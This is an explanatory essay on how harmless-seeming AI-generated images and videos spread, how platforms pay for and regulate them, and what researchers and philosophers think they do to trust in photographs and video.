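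The pope picture meets some of these conditions. It made a strong impression, and many viewers learned a day or more later that it was fake. But few people thought hard about a coat, which should weaken the effect. Someone might also remember that the picture was fake and still have a slightly stronger sense that popes live in luxury. These experiments measure that kind of attitude, and forgetting that the picture was fake is a separate problem. Guo, Zhong and Hu found that participants generally remembered corrections after a week, but those participants had read an explicit verdict on every headline and rated how much it surprised them, which is more memorable than seeing a small note under a tweet.

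### Three people who share the same picture

A platform records a repost the same way whatever the person's reason for sharing. Suppose three people repost the AI image of the pope in a coat. Dora examined the picture, decided it was real and wanted her friends to see it. Emil knew it was fake and posted it for a laugh. Farid thought it was a great coat and never considered whether the picture was real.

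What people say afterwards doesn't separate the three well either. Chrissy Teigen, a model with almost 13 million Twitter followers, is a famous example of someone who fell for the picture, but she wrote that she "didnt give it a second thought", which makes her more like Farid than Dora. The distinction matters because the three need different remedies. Better skill at spotting fakes would help Dora, a reminder to think about truth might help Farid, and neither would stop Emil.

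In four studies reported in *Individual differences in sharing false political information on social media*, Buchanan, Perach and colleagues (2024) asked people whether they had ever shared made-up political stories. Between 9% and 13% of participants admitted sharing one that they thought was made up at the time, and between 16% and 26% said they had shared one that they later found out was made up. The samples were not representative, and one consisted entirely of Trump voters. In two of the studies, only about 2% said they had shared news they believed was made up in the past month. The question also didn't distinguish people who passed a story off as true from those who added "look at this nonsense".

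Few people say they share doubtful items for amusement. *No one is immune to misinformation* covers subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter, who should be warier than most, yet 24% were willing to share possible misinformation. Asked why they had shared things they weren't sure about, 12.4% said for entertainment, about 37% because they seemed interesting and 38.3% to get a second opinion. Unlike Dora, Emil and Farid, the last group had asked whether the item was real and shared it to find out, but a friend who sees the repost may take it as an endorsement.

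These surveys cover news and claims, and the proportions are probably different for funny pictures, since people hardly need an excuse to share a fake one. AI models can produce the jokes. In *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (2025), raters scored memes made by an AI model alone higher on average for humour, creativity and shareability than memes made by people, with or without AI help. Most of the advantage came from memes about work. A captioned meme rarely fools anybody because its form makes clear that it is a joke, but the form of Emil's picture of the pope does not.

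Xue and colleagues used silent clips on health, environmental and entertainment topics and found that people who were overconfident about telling AI video from real footage tended to have stronger intentions to share. That fits someone who looks at a video and misjudges it. This is only an association, though, and people who like sharing videos may simply be more confident.

The best attempt to separate all three comes from Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, who published a set of experiments on political headlines in *Nature* in 2021. Participants said they would share many false headlines that other participants, asked only about accuracy, recognised as false. In one experiment, half the participants simply decided what to share, and the other half had to rate each headline's accuracy before deciding. The researchers could then divide up the false headlines that people would ordinarily share:

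- About 51% were no longer shared once people had to consider accuracy, which the researchers put down to inattention. These are Farid's.
- About 33% were still shared by people who had rated them accurate. These are Dora's.
- About 16% were still shared by people who had rated them inaccurate. These are Emil's.

The design probably overstates how much sharing comes from inattention. People who have just told a researcher that a headline is false may be embarrassed to admit they would share it, so some of those in Farid's group may actually share knowingly, like Emil. Critics have also questioned how much a reminder achieves outside such a demanding test. Jon Roozenbeek, Alexandra Freeman and Sander van der Linden repeated an earlier experiment in which participants rated the accuracy of one item before seeing COVID-19 headlines, and found a smaller effect than the original. Pennycook and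 David Rand later pooled 20 experiments and found that such prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by about 10%. If half of this sharing came from inattention, one might expect a reminder to do more. The defence is that one reminder holds people's attention only briefly, whereas participants in the *Nature* experiment had to judge every headline.

Gizem Ceylan, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood argued in 2023 that people share false news out of habit, because platforms have rewarded them for sharing. In their studies, the 15% of participants with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30% to 40% of the false news shared.

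Guo, Zhong and Hu's experiment, which used pictures, is also relevant to Farid's work. A separate group of 150 people rated their belief in the same headlines without judging the images first. They believed the false headlines slightly more than people who had judged the images (4.4 against 4.1), and believed the true ones equally. Looking closely at the picture therefore seems to have helped a little without making people suspicious of real news. But the difference was barely statistically significant, and being in a study had already given participants a reason to think about whether the stories were true.

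## How far the images travel and who earns from them

Surveys and experiments can suggest why people share a fake, but measuring how far it travels requires platform records. X publishes the Community Notes its users write, many of them to point out that a picture is AI-generated. Two research groups have used these notes to compare AI posts with other misleading posts.

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025, each with at least one note that other users had rated helpful. They used Gemma 3, a Google language model, to find the posts that note writers had called AI-generated, and counted 6,024, or 7.33% of the total.

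The AI posts were more often about entertainment than the other misleading posts were (18.73% against 9.89%) and less often about health (3.80% against 11.22%). Politics was still their largest topic, at 38.78%. The AI entertainment posts, which are closest to harmless-seeming fakes, number only about 1,100 over two years.

Gemma also rated how believable and how harmful each post was. It put 76.83% of the AI posts in the lowest category for believability, compared with 61.50% of the others, and 38.13% in the lowest category for harm, compared with 27.61% of the others. These ratings are a language model's guesses about a general audience, and nobody asked viewers what they believed. The prompt told Gemma that fact-checkers had already found every post misleading, which may have lowered its believability ratings. Three human coders compared 100 pairs of posts and agreed with the model about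 which was more believable 83% of the time. But each pair contained one post Gemma had rated "high" and one it had rated "low", so the check covered only the clearest differences.

On average, the AI posts got 40% more views, 17% more reposts and 48% more likes than the other misleading posts. Some of that gap could have other causes. For example, 87% of the AI posts contained a picture or video, compared with 70% of the others, and posts with pictures or video got more reposts whether or not they used AI.

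The researchers therefore used a regression, which estimates how much one attribute matters among posts that are otherwise alike. They chose a type suited to counts that are small for most posts and very large for a few. It models the logarithm of a post's expected reposts as a sum of terms, one for each attribute, so each term multiplies the expected number by e raised to that term. The term for being AI-generated was 0.148, and e^0.148 is about 1.16, so an AI-generated post got about 16% more reposts on average than a misleading post that was not AI-generated but had the same topic, tone, rated believability, rated harm, type of media and month, and came from an account of similar size, age and status. Using the same method, the researchers found that AI-generated posts got 19% more likes and 12% more views.

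The regression can't correct for how posts got into the data. A fake rabbit video is included only if someone wrote a note about it and others rated the note helpful. People have more reason to do that for a false claim about a vaccine than for a rabbit video, unless the video has spread widely. If note writers ignore AI jokes that few people see and flag only the popular ones, AI posts will look more viral in these data than they are.

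### Likes, reposts and going viral

The other study, *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026), leaves out text-only posts. Its dataset, CONVEX, is built from notes about misleading pictures and videos and covers January 2021 to January 2026. It has 66,135 note-post pairs for images and 86,131 for videos. The researchers used keywords and Gemma 3 to sort the posts into miscaptioned (real footage with a false description), edited and AI-generated. About 16% of the image entries and 13% of the video entries were AI-generated. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with the "AI" label for 91% of the images and 87% of the videos.

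They added up each post's reposts, likes and replies, and called it viral if its total was in the top 1% for that month among posts of the same type, image or video. They then defined a Virality Share for each category c in each month m:

V(c, m) = P(c | viral, m) / P(c | m)

V is a category's share of viral posts divided by its share of all posts. If 16% of misleading images were AI-generated, and 25% of viral misleading images were, V would be 25/16, or about 1.56. The researchers found that average for AI images, compared with 1.25 for AI video and slightly below 1 for both miscaptioned images and miscaptioned videos.

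The Virality Share of 1.56 is based on few posts. The image entries average roughly 2,000 a month, and about 20 of them count as viral. With the measured advantage, about five of those would be AI-generated, compared with about three if AI images had no advantage. The researchers find AI posts over-represented in most months, which is better evidence than any single month's figure.

Chrysidis and colleagues also compared types of reaction. They took the logarithm of each post's reposts, replies and likes, and expressed each as a distance from that month's average in standard deviations. From these they calculated an Engagement Index:

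E = z(reposts) + z(replies) − 2 z(likes)

A post scores high if people repost and argue about it more than they like it, and low if they mostly like it. AI posts scored lower than miscaptioned ones. The researchers call this passive engagement, which fits pictures that are pleasant to look at and leave little to argue about.

This is compatible with Drolsbach and colleagues' finding that AI posts get more reposts, because the index measures reposts and replies relative to likes. An AI picture with average replies, reposts half a standard deviation above average and likes one standard deviation above would score 0.5 + 0 − 2, or −1.5, even though people reposted it more than most. Drolsbach and colleagues' averages show the same pattern, with about 11 reposts for every 100 likes on AI posts and 14 on the others. After their controls, AI posts' leads in reposts (16%) and likes (19%) are much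 closer to each other, so much of the tilt towards likes probably comes from the subjects and format of AI posts.

Both studies found that AI posts get more attention, especially likes, than other misleading posts on X. Neither compares AI posts with true posts or reports how many synthetic images circulate without a note.

### How quickly notes arrive

CONVEX also records how long users take to write a note and whether enough raters agree about it.

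| Type of misleading post | Virality Share | Median hours to first note | Posts on which raters reached a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned image | 0.91 | 9.4 | 28.4% |
| Edited image | 1.02 | 8.5 | 30.4% |
| AI image | 1.56 | 11.7 | 30.5% |
| Miscaptioned video | 0.97 | 9.1 | 29.5% |
| Edited video | 1.13 | 9.8 | 29.9% |
| AI video | 1.25 | 11.3 | 36.2% |

AI posts wait longest for their first note, perhaps because few people feel an urgent need to correct a charming picture. Raters agree more often about notes on AI videos than about notes on other videos, and they rate 81% of the former helpful, against 71% of the latter. Notes on AI still images have almost no such advantage over notes on edited pictures. Even for AI videos, raters never reached a verdict on nearly two thirds of the posts, so viewers of those posts saw no note.

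Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that raters agree about AI videos because the clips still contain visible mistakes and because note writers can cite a detection tool. Some writers link to a chatbot's answer as evidence, but these answers can be wrong. In the researchers' test on images from X, the chatbot model Grok 4.1 Fast detected only 52% of the AI images and wrongly labeled 21% of the authentic ones as AI. Raters may therefore agree on a note that is wrong.

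### Pages that post little else

On X, the accounts behind misleading AI posts seldom appeared twice in the data. Drolsbach and colleagues counted 1.44 misleading posts per author for AI posts and 2.43 for other posts. On Facebook, some pages post dozens of synthetic images at a time.

In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI images. The median page had 81,000 followers. Forty-three of the pages posted houses or cabins, 28 posted children, 19 posted wood carvings and 13 posted Jesus. "Shrimp Jesus", a figure of Christ made partly of shrimp, became the best-known example of the genre. A related picture of Jesus as a crab worshipped by other crabs, captioned "Made it with my own hands!", got 209,000 reactions.

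Hardly anyone could have believed the crab was real. Its caption was reused because it had worked on other pictures, such as one of an elderly person beside a carving. Other captions asked directly for a response, such as "This is my first cake! I will be glad for your marks" on a picture of a cake. Posts with nearly that wording gathered over a million interactions in about three months. Some commenters clearly took the pictures as real, and congratulated a child in an AI-generated image on a painting. Others warned that the images were AI-generated.

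The most successful picture was a much duller image of a kitchen, with small faults in the stove knobs and cabinet handles. It got 1.9 million reactions and 40 million views, which made it one of Facebook's ten most-viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023. The page that posted it had previously been about cooking. Nothing about the kitchen was alarming or very surprising, so theories of rumour don't explain its spread well, and many viewers probably just liked the room.

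Many people who saw such pictures did not follow the pages that posted them. Meta, which owns Facebook, reports the share of main-feed views that goes to "unconnected posts", which come from sources a user doesn't follow and no friend has shared. That share rose from 8% in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. The figure covers all kinds of post, so it shows how an AI image could reach strangers but not how often this happened. DiResta and Goldstein add that after they clicked on some AI images for their research, Facebook began recommending other AI images on unrelated themes.

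Some pages began with followers who had signed up for something else. Fifty of the 125 pages had changed their names. "Life Nature" had been the page of a touring band called Rock the Nation USA, with about 9,400 followers, until somebody took it over in December 2023. It gained more than 300,000 followers within about a week of being renamed, which looks too sudden to be natural.

DiResta and Goldstein sorted the pages by what they did with their audiences. Spam pages put a link to an ad-filled website in the first comment. One group of pages that posted images of cabins linked to a site that supposedly explained how to build them. Scam pages offered products that did not exist or tried to get personal details from commenters. The remaining pages only collected followers, and in The Conversation the researchers described some of these as creators innocuously trying to grow. They did not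 interview any page owners, so they had to infer motives from behaviour.

The researchers found pages by searching for repeated captions and following Facebook's recommendations, and they identified AI images partly by visible errors such as extra fingers. They would have missed pages that chose their images carefully or mixed them with real photographs, and most of the captions they found were in English. The 125 pages show how the business worked but not how common it was on Facebook.

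Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports more than 360 million items on Facebook with an "AI info" label that at least one user saw during 29 days of October 2024. Users saw those labels over 380 billion times, or about 1,000 times per item on average, so the kitchen's 40 million views were far from typical. The count covers only items whose makers declared the use of AI or whose files carried a signal that Meta could detect. It therefore leaves out most harmless-seeming fakes, which are unlabelled.

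### Payment by the view

A Facebook page that earns money from ads on its own website has to persuade people to leave Facebook. Creator payment programmes remove that step by paying for the attention a post gets on the platform. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand AI slop, says that TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram fund slop through these programmes while building their own tools for making AI content. It also notes that people who despise slop in their feeds may be tempted to produce it for a payout.

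The most widely quoted estimate of the money comes from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing tools. *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026) reports that Kapwing examined 15,000 of the most popular YouTube channels and found 278 that posted only AI-generated videos. Together these channels had 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers. Kapwing estimated that they could earn about $117 million a year, an average of roughly $420,000 per channel, although a few large channels probably take most of it. The total covers every kind of AI video, including cartoons that nobody would mistake for footage, and how much of the money goes to fakes that look real is unknown.

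A payment based on views is the same whether viewers were amused or deceived. The Philippine fact-checking organisation VERA Files investigated a Facebook page, created in April 2026, that posted videos of an AI-generated news anchor promising parents up to 10,000 pesos for their children's schooling. No such benefit existed, but the clips drew more than 1.5 million views (Docot, 2026, *Truth, a casualty in Meta's content monetization program*). VERA Files also found at least five other pages that kept their Meta monetization status after fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged them for false content. Two of them had held that status since 2019. The anchor videos could lead parents to waste time or give away personal details, so they were not harmless-seeming fakes, but they attracted viewers in much the same way as the kitchen did.

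### Rules against slop

Platforms can discourage slop by removing it, not paying for it or not recommending it. Meta first targeted spam in general. Fortune reported that accounts trying to game Facebook's distribution, including those whose captions had nothing to do with their pictures, would get fewer views and less money. That would seem to cover a picture of a crab with a caption about handmade goods. Tubefilter's *The fight against "unoriginal" content (including AI slop) is coming to Facebook* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Meta said it would also deny payments to accounts that kept posting unoriginal material. Nation Thailand's *Meta tightens Facebook rules to reward original content and curb copycats* (2026) reports that Meta revised its definition of original content in March 2026. Rules about originality work best against copies, but an image generator can make a new picture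 each time.

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, named managing AI slop as a priority for 2026. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June the company had shut down 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and was testing surveys that asked viewers to help identify slop. People who make videos without showing their faces complained that the crackdown was hurting them too.

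In July YouTube specified which videos cannot earn advertising money. According to TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」* (2026), the rule covers low-quality repetitive videos, emotionally manipulative ones, and those in which AI-generated people discuss sensitive subjects. A channel that uploads many such videos loses its advertising income. A single clip of rabbits on a trampoline would probably not trigger the penalty, but hundreds of nearly identical animal clips on one channel might. Being AI-generated does not by itself disqualify a video, according to McClure's *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* (2026).

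*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform rules, found only six platforms that limited earning from AI content, mostly communities for writers, artists and musicians. Three of them (Medium, Pixiv and Reddit) banned earning from it entirely. The study found no platform that offered a way to appeal decisions made under these rules.

In August 2026 Instagram said it would demote AI-generated influencers who did not label their accounts, but Bell (2026), in *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*, pointed out that it was leaving other kinds of AI slop alone. On 2 December Meta went further and stopped recommending unlabelled realistic AI images, video and audio on Facebook and Instagram. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule can lose recommendations altogether. Makers can restore a post's reach by adding a label or successfully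 appealing. Sunnetci (2026), in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*, notes that a label does not itself reduce a post's visibility.

The change matters particularly for still images, which needed no label according to Meta's earlier help page. The page gave a picture of a person riding a bull as an example. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) confirms that the new rule also covers photorealistic stills. The kitchen image would now need a label, but the crab Jesus probably would not, because the rule exempts obviously unreal content, as Dupré (2026) explains in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*.

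Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the rule well, and Instagram admits that its systems can't identify every AI post. For CONVEX, Chrysidis and colleagues tested three specialised detectors and three general AI models on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-generated. All six caught a smaller share of AI images from late 2025 than from early 2023, with the detector RINE falling from 75% to 39%. Each system also wrongly flagged between 15% and 31% of the authentic images as AI. Newer models do better, at least on portraits, and Meta can also read signals embedded in files. But if Meta relied on a detector with those error rates, it would cut the reach of many real photographs and miss many AI-generated ones.

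Meta also has reasons to want more AI content. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in a 2024 call that the company would probably add "a whole new category of content" made by AI, according to 404 Media's *Zuckerberg*. The December rule fits that plan, since a labelled picture of a kitchen can still reach 40 million people. YouTube stopped paying for AI-generated music in December 2026, according to *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026), but AI-generated video that follows its rules can still earn money.

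## The main views of what they do to trust

The synthetic kitchen on Facebook got 40 million views, but nobody knows whether any of its viewers later doubted a real photograph. Some writers think such images do little harm, while others expect them to spread doubt about all pictures, give liars an excuse to call real pictures fake, make people stop caring what is real, or teach a useful caution. Several of these five views could be true at once. Most of the writers had fake videos of politicians in mind, so their arguments need further support before they can be applied to videos of bouncing rabbits.

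### Little harm

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues against alarm about generative AI on the grounds that making false content easier to produce does not make people want more of it. Extra false stories would spread further only if such stories were scarce, or if many people were looking for them and failing to find any. They are already free and plentiful, most go unnoticed, and the average internet user sees very few. A small group of very active users reads most of them, and these users stand out for low trust in institutions or strong partisanship, not for better access.

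Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubt that better fakes would change much. Photoshop has let people make realistic false pictures for decades, and most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, where they would rarely see better fakes. AI can help reliable journalists too. Because reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to raise the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as it raises the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance.

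Few people who watch the rabbits are looking for false news. They want a moment's pleasure, which real animal clips already gave them. Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that attention is limited, so more false content does not mean that people see more of it. This part of the argument works less well for such clips. If AI rabbits replace real ones in a viewer's ten minutes of scrolling, she watches no more video than before, but a larger share of it is fake, which is what concerns people who worry about doubt.

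Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* that AI makes disinformation cheaper without letting anyone do something new. For Facebook pages that post dozens of AI images of cabins and kitchens, however, the lower cost made the business possible.

Another reason for calm is that faked photographs were common long before AI, as *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) describes. Old trick postcards showed a hunter in Iowa shooting rabbits the size of elephants, which probably fooled nobody. William Mumler's "spirit photographs", which he made with multiple exposures, did convince many people. After his trial in 1869, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Film-makers used toy boats to fake naval battles from the Spanish-American War of 1898, and newspapers routinely altered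 pictures by hand. Then journalists made accuracy part of their professional identity, and "fake", once a neutral word for a technique, became an insult.

Habgood-Coote concludes that people have always relied on photographers, editors and printers as well as the camera. These professionals followed certain norms and punished colleagues who broke them. He calls this diffuse reliance, and compares it to the way someone reading a thermometer relies on whoever designed and maintained it. On this account, a deceptive AI video is one more breach of norms that people have always broken to some extent. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography*, a short version of his argument, adds that the collapse of trust that seemed imminent in 2018 did not happen.

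Habgood-Coote also thought convincing deepfakes were hard to make. That is no longer true, but the argument about norms doesn't depend on it. A bigger problem is that the norms took decades to establish and took hold in newsrooms, where an editor could fire a photographer. No one has that power over an anonymous TikTok account, so the history gives more reason to trust news photographs than clips of garden animals.

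### How many fakes could do harm

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tried to estimate how many AI fakes matter. It suspected AI in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, according to its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025). By October 2026 AI content made up nearly a quarter of what it checked. Joseph O'Leary, its training manager, asked in the charity's *What's the harm?* (2026) how many of these items cause harm.

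Full Fact and the University of Westminster assessed 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that people in the UK saw between January 2025 and March 2026. According to Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, 46 of them (41.1%) had a substantive potential to cause specific harm, such as unrest, financial loss or damage to health. The other 66 (58.9%) had little or none. A later example of a mild fake is a clip that appears to show the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who died in 1975, lecturing on totalitarianism. Full Fact's *AI video of philosopher Hannah Arendt shared online* (2026) found that the clip was AI-generated and paraphrased her published work, so a viewer who believed it was real would still learn roughly what she thought.

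These figures describe potential harm, which the researchers judged with a scoring model, not observed harm. The items included fabricated audio and false chatbot statements as well as images. Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that matter, so the harmful share of all AI images is probably lower than 41%. That would fit the low harm ratings that Drolsbach and colleagues found for AI posts on X.

But the researchers also judged that 94 of the 112 items gave people a substantially false or misleading understanding. Only 46 items were potentially harmful, so at least 48 misled people without much prospect of specific harm. These are the closest thing in the study to harmless-seeming fakes. Full Fact says that misleading items add to the public's reasons to distrust information, so whether these count as harmless depends on whether general distrust counts as a harm.

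### What cute animals can teach people

Animal clips can also do damage by giving people wrong ideas about animals. José Guerrero-Casado and colleagues at the University of Córdoba warned in the journal *Conservation Biology* in 2025 that AI wildlife videos misrepresent how species behave and how common they are. Some show predators playing with their prey. The researchers feared that viewers would lose touch with real nature, think threatened species were thriving, or want wild animals as pets. They did not test whether viewers came to believe any of this.

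Older studies give the warning some support. In 2011 Stephen Ross, Vivian Vreeman and Elizabeth Lonsdorf showed people photographs of a chimpanzee, an endangered species. People who saw it with a human nearby were 35.5% more likely to think wild chimpanzees were doing well than people who saw the same picture without the human. The photographs were composites, so the experiment comes close to testing a harmless-seeming fake.

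Anna Nekaris and colleagues studied more than 12,000 comments on a YouTube video of someone tickling a slow loris, a threatened primate. In the first months about a quarter of the commenters said they wanted one. That share fell as facts about the species became more common in the comments. The loris was real, which suggests that a charming scene can mislead people whether or not AI made it. AI makes it easy to produce charming scenes that no animal would act out.

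Rabbits are in no danger of extinction, so a false belief that they love trampolines does little harm. None of these studies measured trust in pictures. Someone could believe an AI clip of a lion cuddling a lamb, learn something false about lions, and still trust news photographs as much as before.

### General doubt

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, compares deepfakes to harmless snakes that look venomous. Some harmless king snakes have nearly the same coloured bands as venomous coral snakes. The bands are a reliable sign of danger where only coral snakes live, but a much weaker one where king snakes are common too. Fallis argues that fakes weaken video as evidence in the same way. People could treat a video of an event as strong evidence that it happened, partly because faking one was so expensive. Once fakes are cheap,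 there are more videos of things that never happened, so every video, including the genuine ones, carries less information.

Fallis uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's definition of information, in which a signal carries information about something to the extent that receiving the signal changes how probable that thing is.

Suppose that 95% of real pictures look convincing and that 90% of fakes do. Let f be the share of all pictures that are fake. The chance that a convincing picture is real is then

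P(real | convincing) = 0.95(1 − f) / [0.95(1 − f) + 0.90f]

If 95% of real pictures and 90% of fakes look convincing, the chance that a convincing picture is real depends on how many pictures are fake. When 5% of 2,000 pictures are fake, 1,805 real pictures and 90 fakes look convincing, so a convincing picture is real about 95% of the time. When 30% are fake, 1,330 real pictures and 540 fakes look convincing, and the chance falls to about 71%.

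When most fakes look convincing, a viewer learns almost nothing from how a picture looks. Someone who knew only that 30% of pictures were fake would put the chance that a given picture was real at 70%, and seeing that it looks convincing would raise that to only 71%. If only 10% of fakes looked convincing, it would raise the chance to about 96%. Better fakes therefore reduce what a viewer can learn by looking, while more of them give her more reason to doubt a picture before she looks.

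These assumptions are more pessimistic than most test results. In the Northwestern and Utrecht experiment, people judged 74% of photographs and 24% of synthetic images to be real. At those rates, if 30% of pictures were fake, about 88% of the pictures people judged real would be real.

Fallis argues in *Seeing is not believing* that even a modest loss matters because people can't check everything and need some sources they can trust without much verifying. When they can't be at an event themselves, video is often the next best thing.

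Regina Rini, also a philosopher, fears a change in kind as well as in degree. According to Habgood-Coote, who rejects her argument, she holds that recordings act as a backstop for testimony, meaning what people tell one another. Recordings let people check particular claims, and they encourage people to speak truthfully, because a speaker knows that a recording might expose a lie. But a backstop must be independent of what it supports. If viewers can believe a video only by trusting whoever posted it, the video becomes more testimony and can no longer act as a backstop.

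Habgood-Coote replies that people can check testimony against other testimony. If three neighbours who dislike one another all report a flood, a listener doesn't need a photograph. If such checks are enough, the loss of video's special status would be a setback, but people could still find out what happened.

The rabbit video doesn't settle any dispute between witnesses, so on Rini's account a clip like it could do damage only by reminding viewers that a recording is no more reliable than its source. In *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, Taylor Matthews describes how viewers might still have that thought when they watch authentic videos. He adds that the loss of trust would itself give people less reason to believe videos in general.

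According to Jeff Hancock, a communication researcher at Stanford University, people usually believe what others tell them until they have a reason not to. This default works well because most messages are honest, and it saves the effort of checking each one. Hancock expects AI to undermine it, at least for a while. Harmless-seeming fakes might weaken it more than political ones, since people see them more often and may discover that a friend's favourite clip was fake. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact, only 3% of people found it very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine or AI-generated, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026).

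The snake example can also support a less alarming conclusion. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) accept that deepfakes may produce more false positives but argue, from the biology of animal signals, that the threat may still be negligible. A hawk that leaves every banded snake alone misses a few meals but avoids a fatal bite, so the bands remain useful to it even where many of the snakes are harmless. Similarly, a person who sees a convincing video of floodwater in her street should probably move her car, even if there is a 29% chance the video is fake.

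### An excuse for liars

In 2019 two American law professors, Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, named the "liar's dividend", the benefit a person gains by falsely calling true evidence fake. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of research, lists Chesney and Citron's other fears, which include manipulated elections and threats to public safety. Unlike these, the liar's dividend doesn't require the liar to make a fake.

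Suppose a recording shows a minister accepting an envelope of cash. When faking such footage took a film studio, calling it fake meant alleging an elaborate plot. Now the minister only has to suggest that somebody used an app, and giving his supporters a reason to suspend judgement may be enough. Chesney and Citron noticed that this advantage, which they call the liar's dividend, grows as the public learns about deepfakes, so campaigns that warn people about fakes also help liars. The rabbit clip might help them too, because it taught millions of people that ordinary-looking security footage can come from an AI model.

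This could happen even if most people's trust in pictures barely changed, because the minister needs doubt only among people who already want to believe him. Hancock, by contrast, worries about a general loss of trust.

Simon, Altay and Mercier think AI adds little to people's ability to dismiss real evidence as fake. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape years before AI could generate realistic video from a text prompt. They argue that partisanship and existing trust in the speaker decide whether a denial works. Simon and Altay (2025) add in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that investigators can check a picture against eyewitness accounts and other pictures of the same event taken from different angles. They wrote that, as of July 2025, systematic research had not shown that the "it's just AI" defence had succeeded widely enough to reshape major political stories.

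Their reply is strongest for public events, which many people film. A tenant who films water coming through her ceiling has only her own recording. If her landlord calls it AI-generated, she may have nothing to compare it with, and a journalist is unlikely to investigate.

### Apathy, and easier deception later

Aviv Ovadya, a technologist who warned about online misinformation before the 2016 American election, fears "reality apathy," in which people face so much misinformation that they stop trying to tell true from false and stop following the news.

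Most detection tests cannot distinguish people who doubt pictures but still care whether they are real from people who don't care, because everyone who takes a test has to answer. Farid reposted the picture of the pope's coat without wondering whether it was real, but he might score well if a researcher asked him to judge it. Ovadya thinks the danger is that more people will come to treat all pictures as Farid treated that one.

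Apathy can begin with a sensible decision. Harris (2022) points out in *Real Fakes* that someone may know how to tell a genuine item from a fake and still find it too much work. Checking the rabbit footage might take five minutes, and the viewer would gain almost nothing, so the right choice is not to bother. If she makes that choice fifty times a day, it could become a habit, and she might then not check a picture that does matter.

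Some people fear that harmless fakes lead more directly to harmful ones. Familiar kinds of picture may come to seem credible, and people who have shared many harmless fakes may feel less uneasy about sharing a serious one. Scammers can also use harmless-seeming fakes to find targets, as happened on some of the Facebook pages that DiResta and Goldstein studied. A picture used this way doesn't have to change anyone's judgement, only attract people who believe it.

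People who hold the little-harm view can answer that viewers know the difference between entertainment and a request for money, just as many people read novels every evening without becoming careless about contracts. But novels are labeled as fiction, while the rabbit clip had a caption about checking a security camera, which implied the footage was real.

### Useful caution

The most hopeful view is that harmless-seeming fakes train people for more serious ones. People can learn from fake rabbits on a trampoline without losing money, as they might in a fraud. Harris suggests that allowing fakes in some parts of the internet lets people study what gives them away and recognise them elsewhere.

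Some loss of trust is also correct. In the calculation above, a viewer who still believes 95% of convincing pictures after the share of fakes has risen to 30% is making a mistake. Lowering her confidence to 71% would improve her judgement, but a survey that recorded only the fall in trust would make it look like damage.

Simon and Altay think people who doubt pictures from unknown accounts may come to rely more on sources they consider authoritative, which would leave established news organisations unharmed or even better off. The two researchers had seen scattered signs of greater scepticism about nature images and viral entertainment videos, but little evidence of widespread doubt about all information.

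In *Welcome to Fake Barn Country* (2023), the philosopher Kathleen Stock thinks that once the public understands deepfakes, people may become too cautious and trust nothing unless clear signs show which recordings are fake. The title comes from a thought experiment about a man in a region full of barn façades who is looking at one of the few real barns. Philosophers dispute whether he knows that it is a barn, but if he knows about the façades, he will probably doubt it.

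Before watching a documentary series about Andy Warhol, she had heard that some of the archive footage was fake, but she missed the notice explaining that only the voice was artificial. She spent the whole series trying to work out which parts were real. The vague warning had made her suspicious without helping her tell the difference.

Viewers also learn the lesson only if they find out that the rabbits were fake, and they are least likely to find out about the most convincing fakes. What they learn from the fakes they do discover may be out of date or wrong. For example, some people have learned to distrust a polished look, which some genuine photographs also have.

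Harris accepts that noticing more fakes could make people reluctant to believe anything, but thinks that getting better at spotting fakes can help if people also know how good they are at it. Someone who catches four fakes in five, and knows it, can reasonably believe the pictures she judges real. If she thinks she catches only half, she may reject those pictures too.

### Cat videos and news photographs

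The views differ mainly on whether people apply the share of fakes among cat videos to news photographs. The formula requires a value for f but doesn't specify which pictures to count.

Suppose 30% of the cat videos in Grace's feed and 1% of the news photographs are fake, she sees equal numbers of each, and she can't tell the fakes by looking. If she judges the two kinds separately, she should give a cat video a 70% chance of being real and a news photograph 99%. If she lumps them together, she will give both about 85%, because 15.5% of everything she sees is fake. That is too low for the news photograph and too high for the cat video. People who expect general doubt predict that viewers will lump the two together, while those who expect little harm, or useful caution, think viewers mostly keep them separate.

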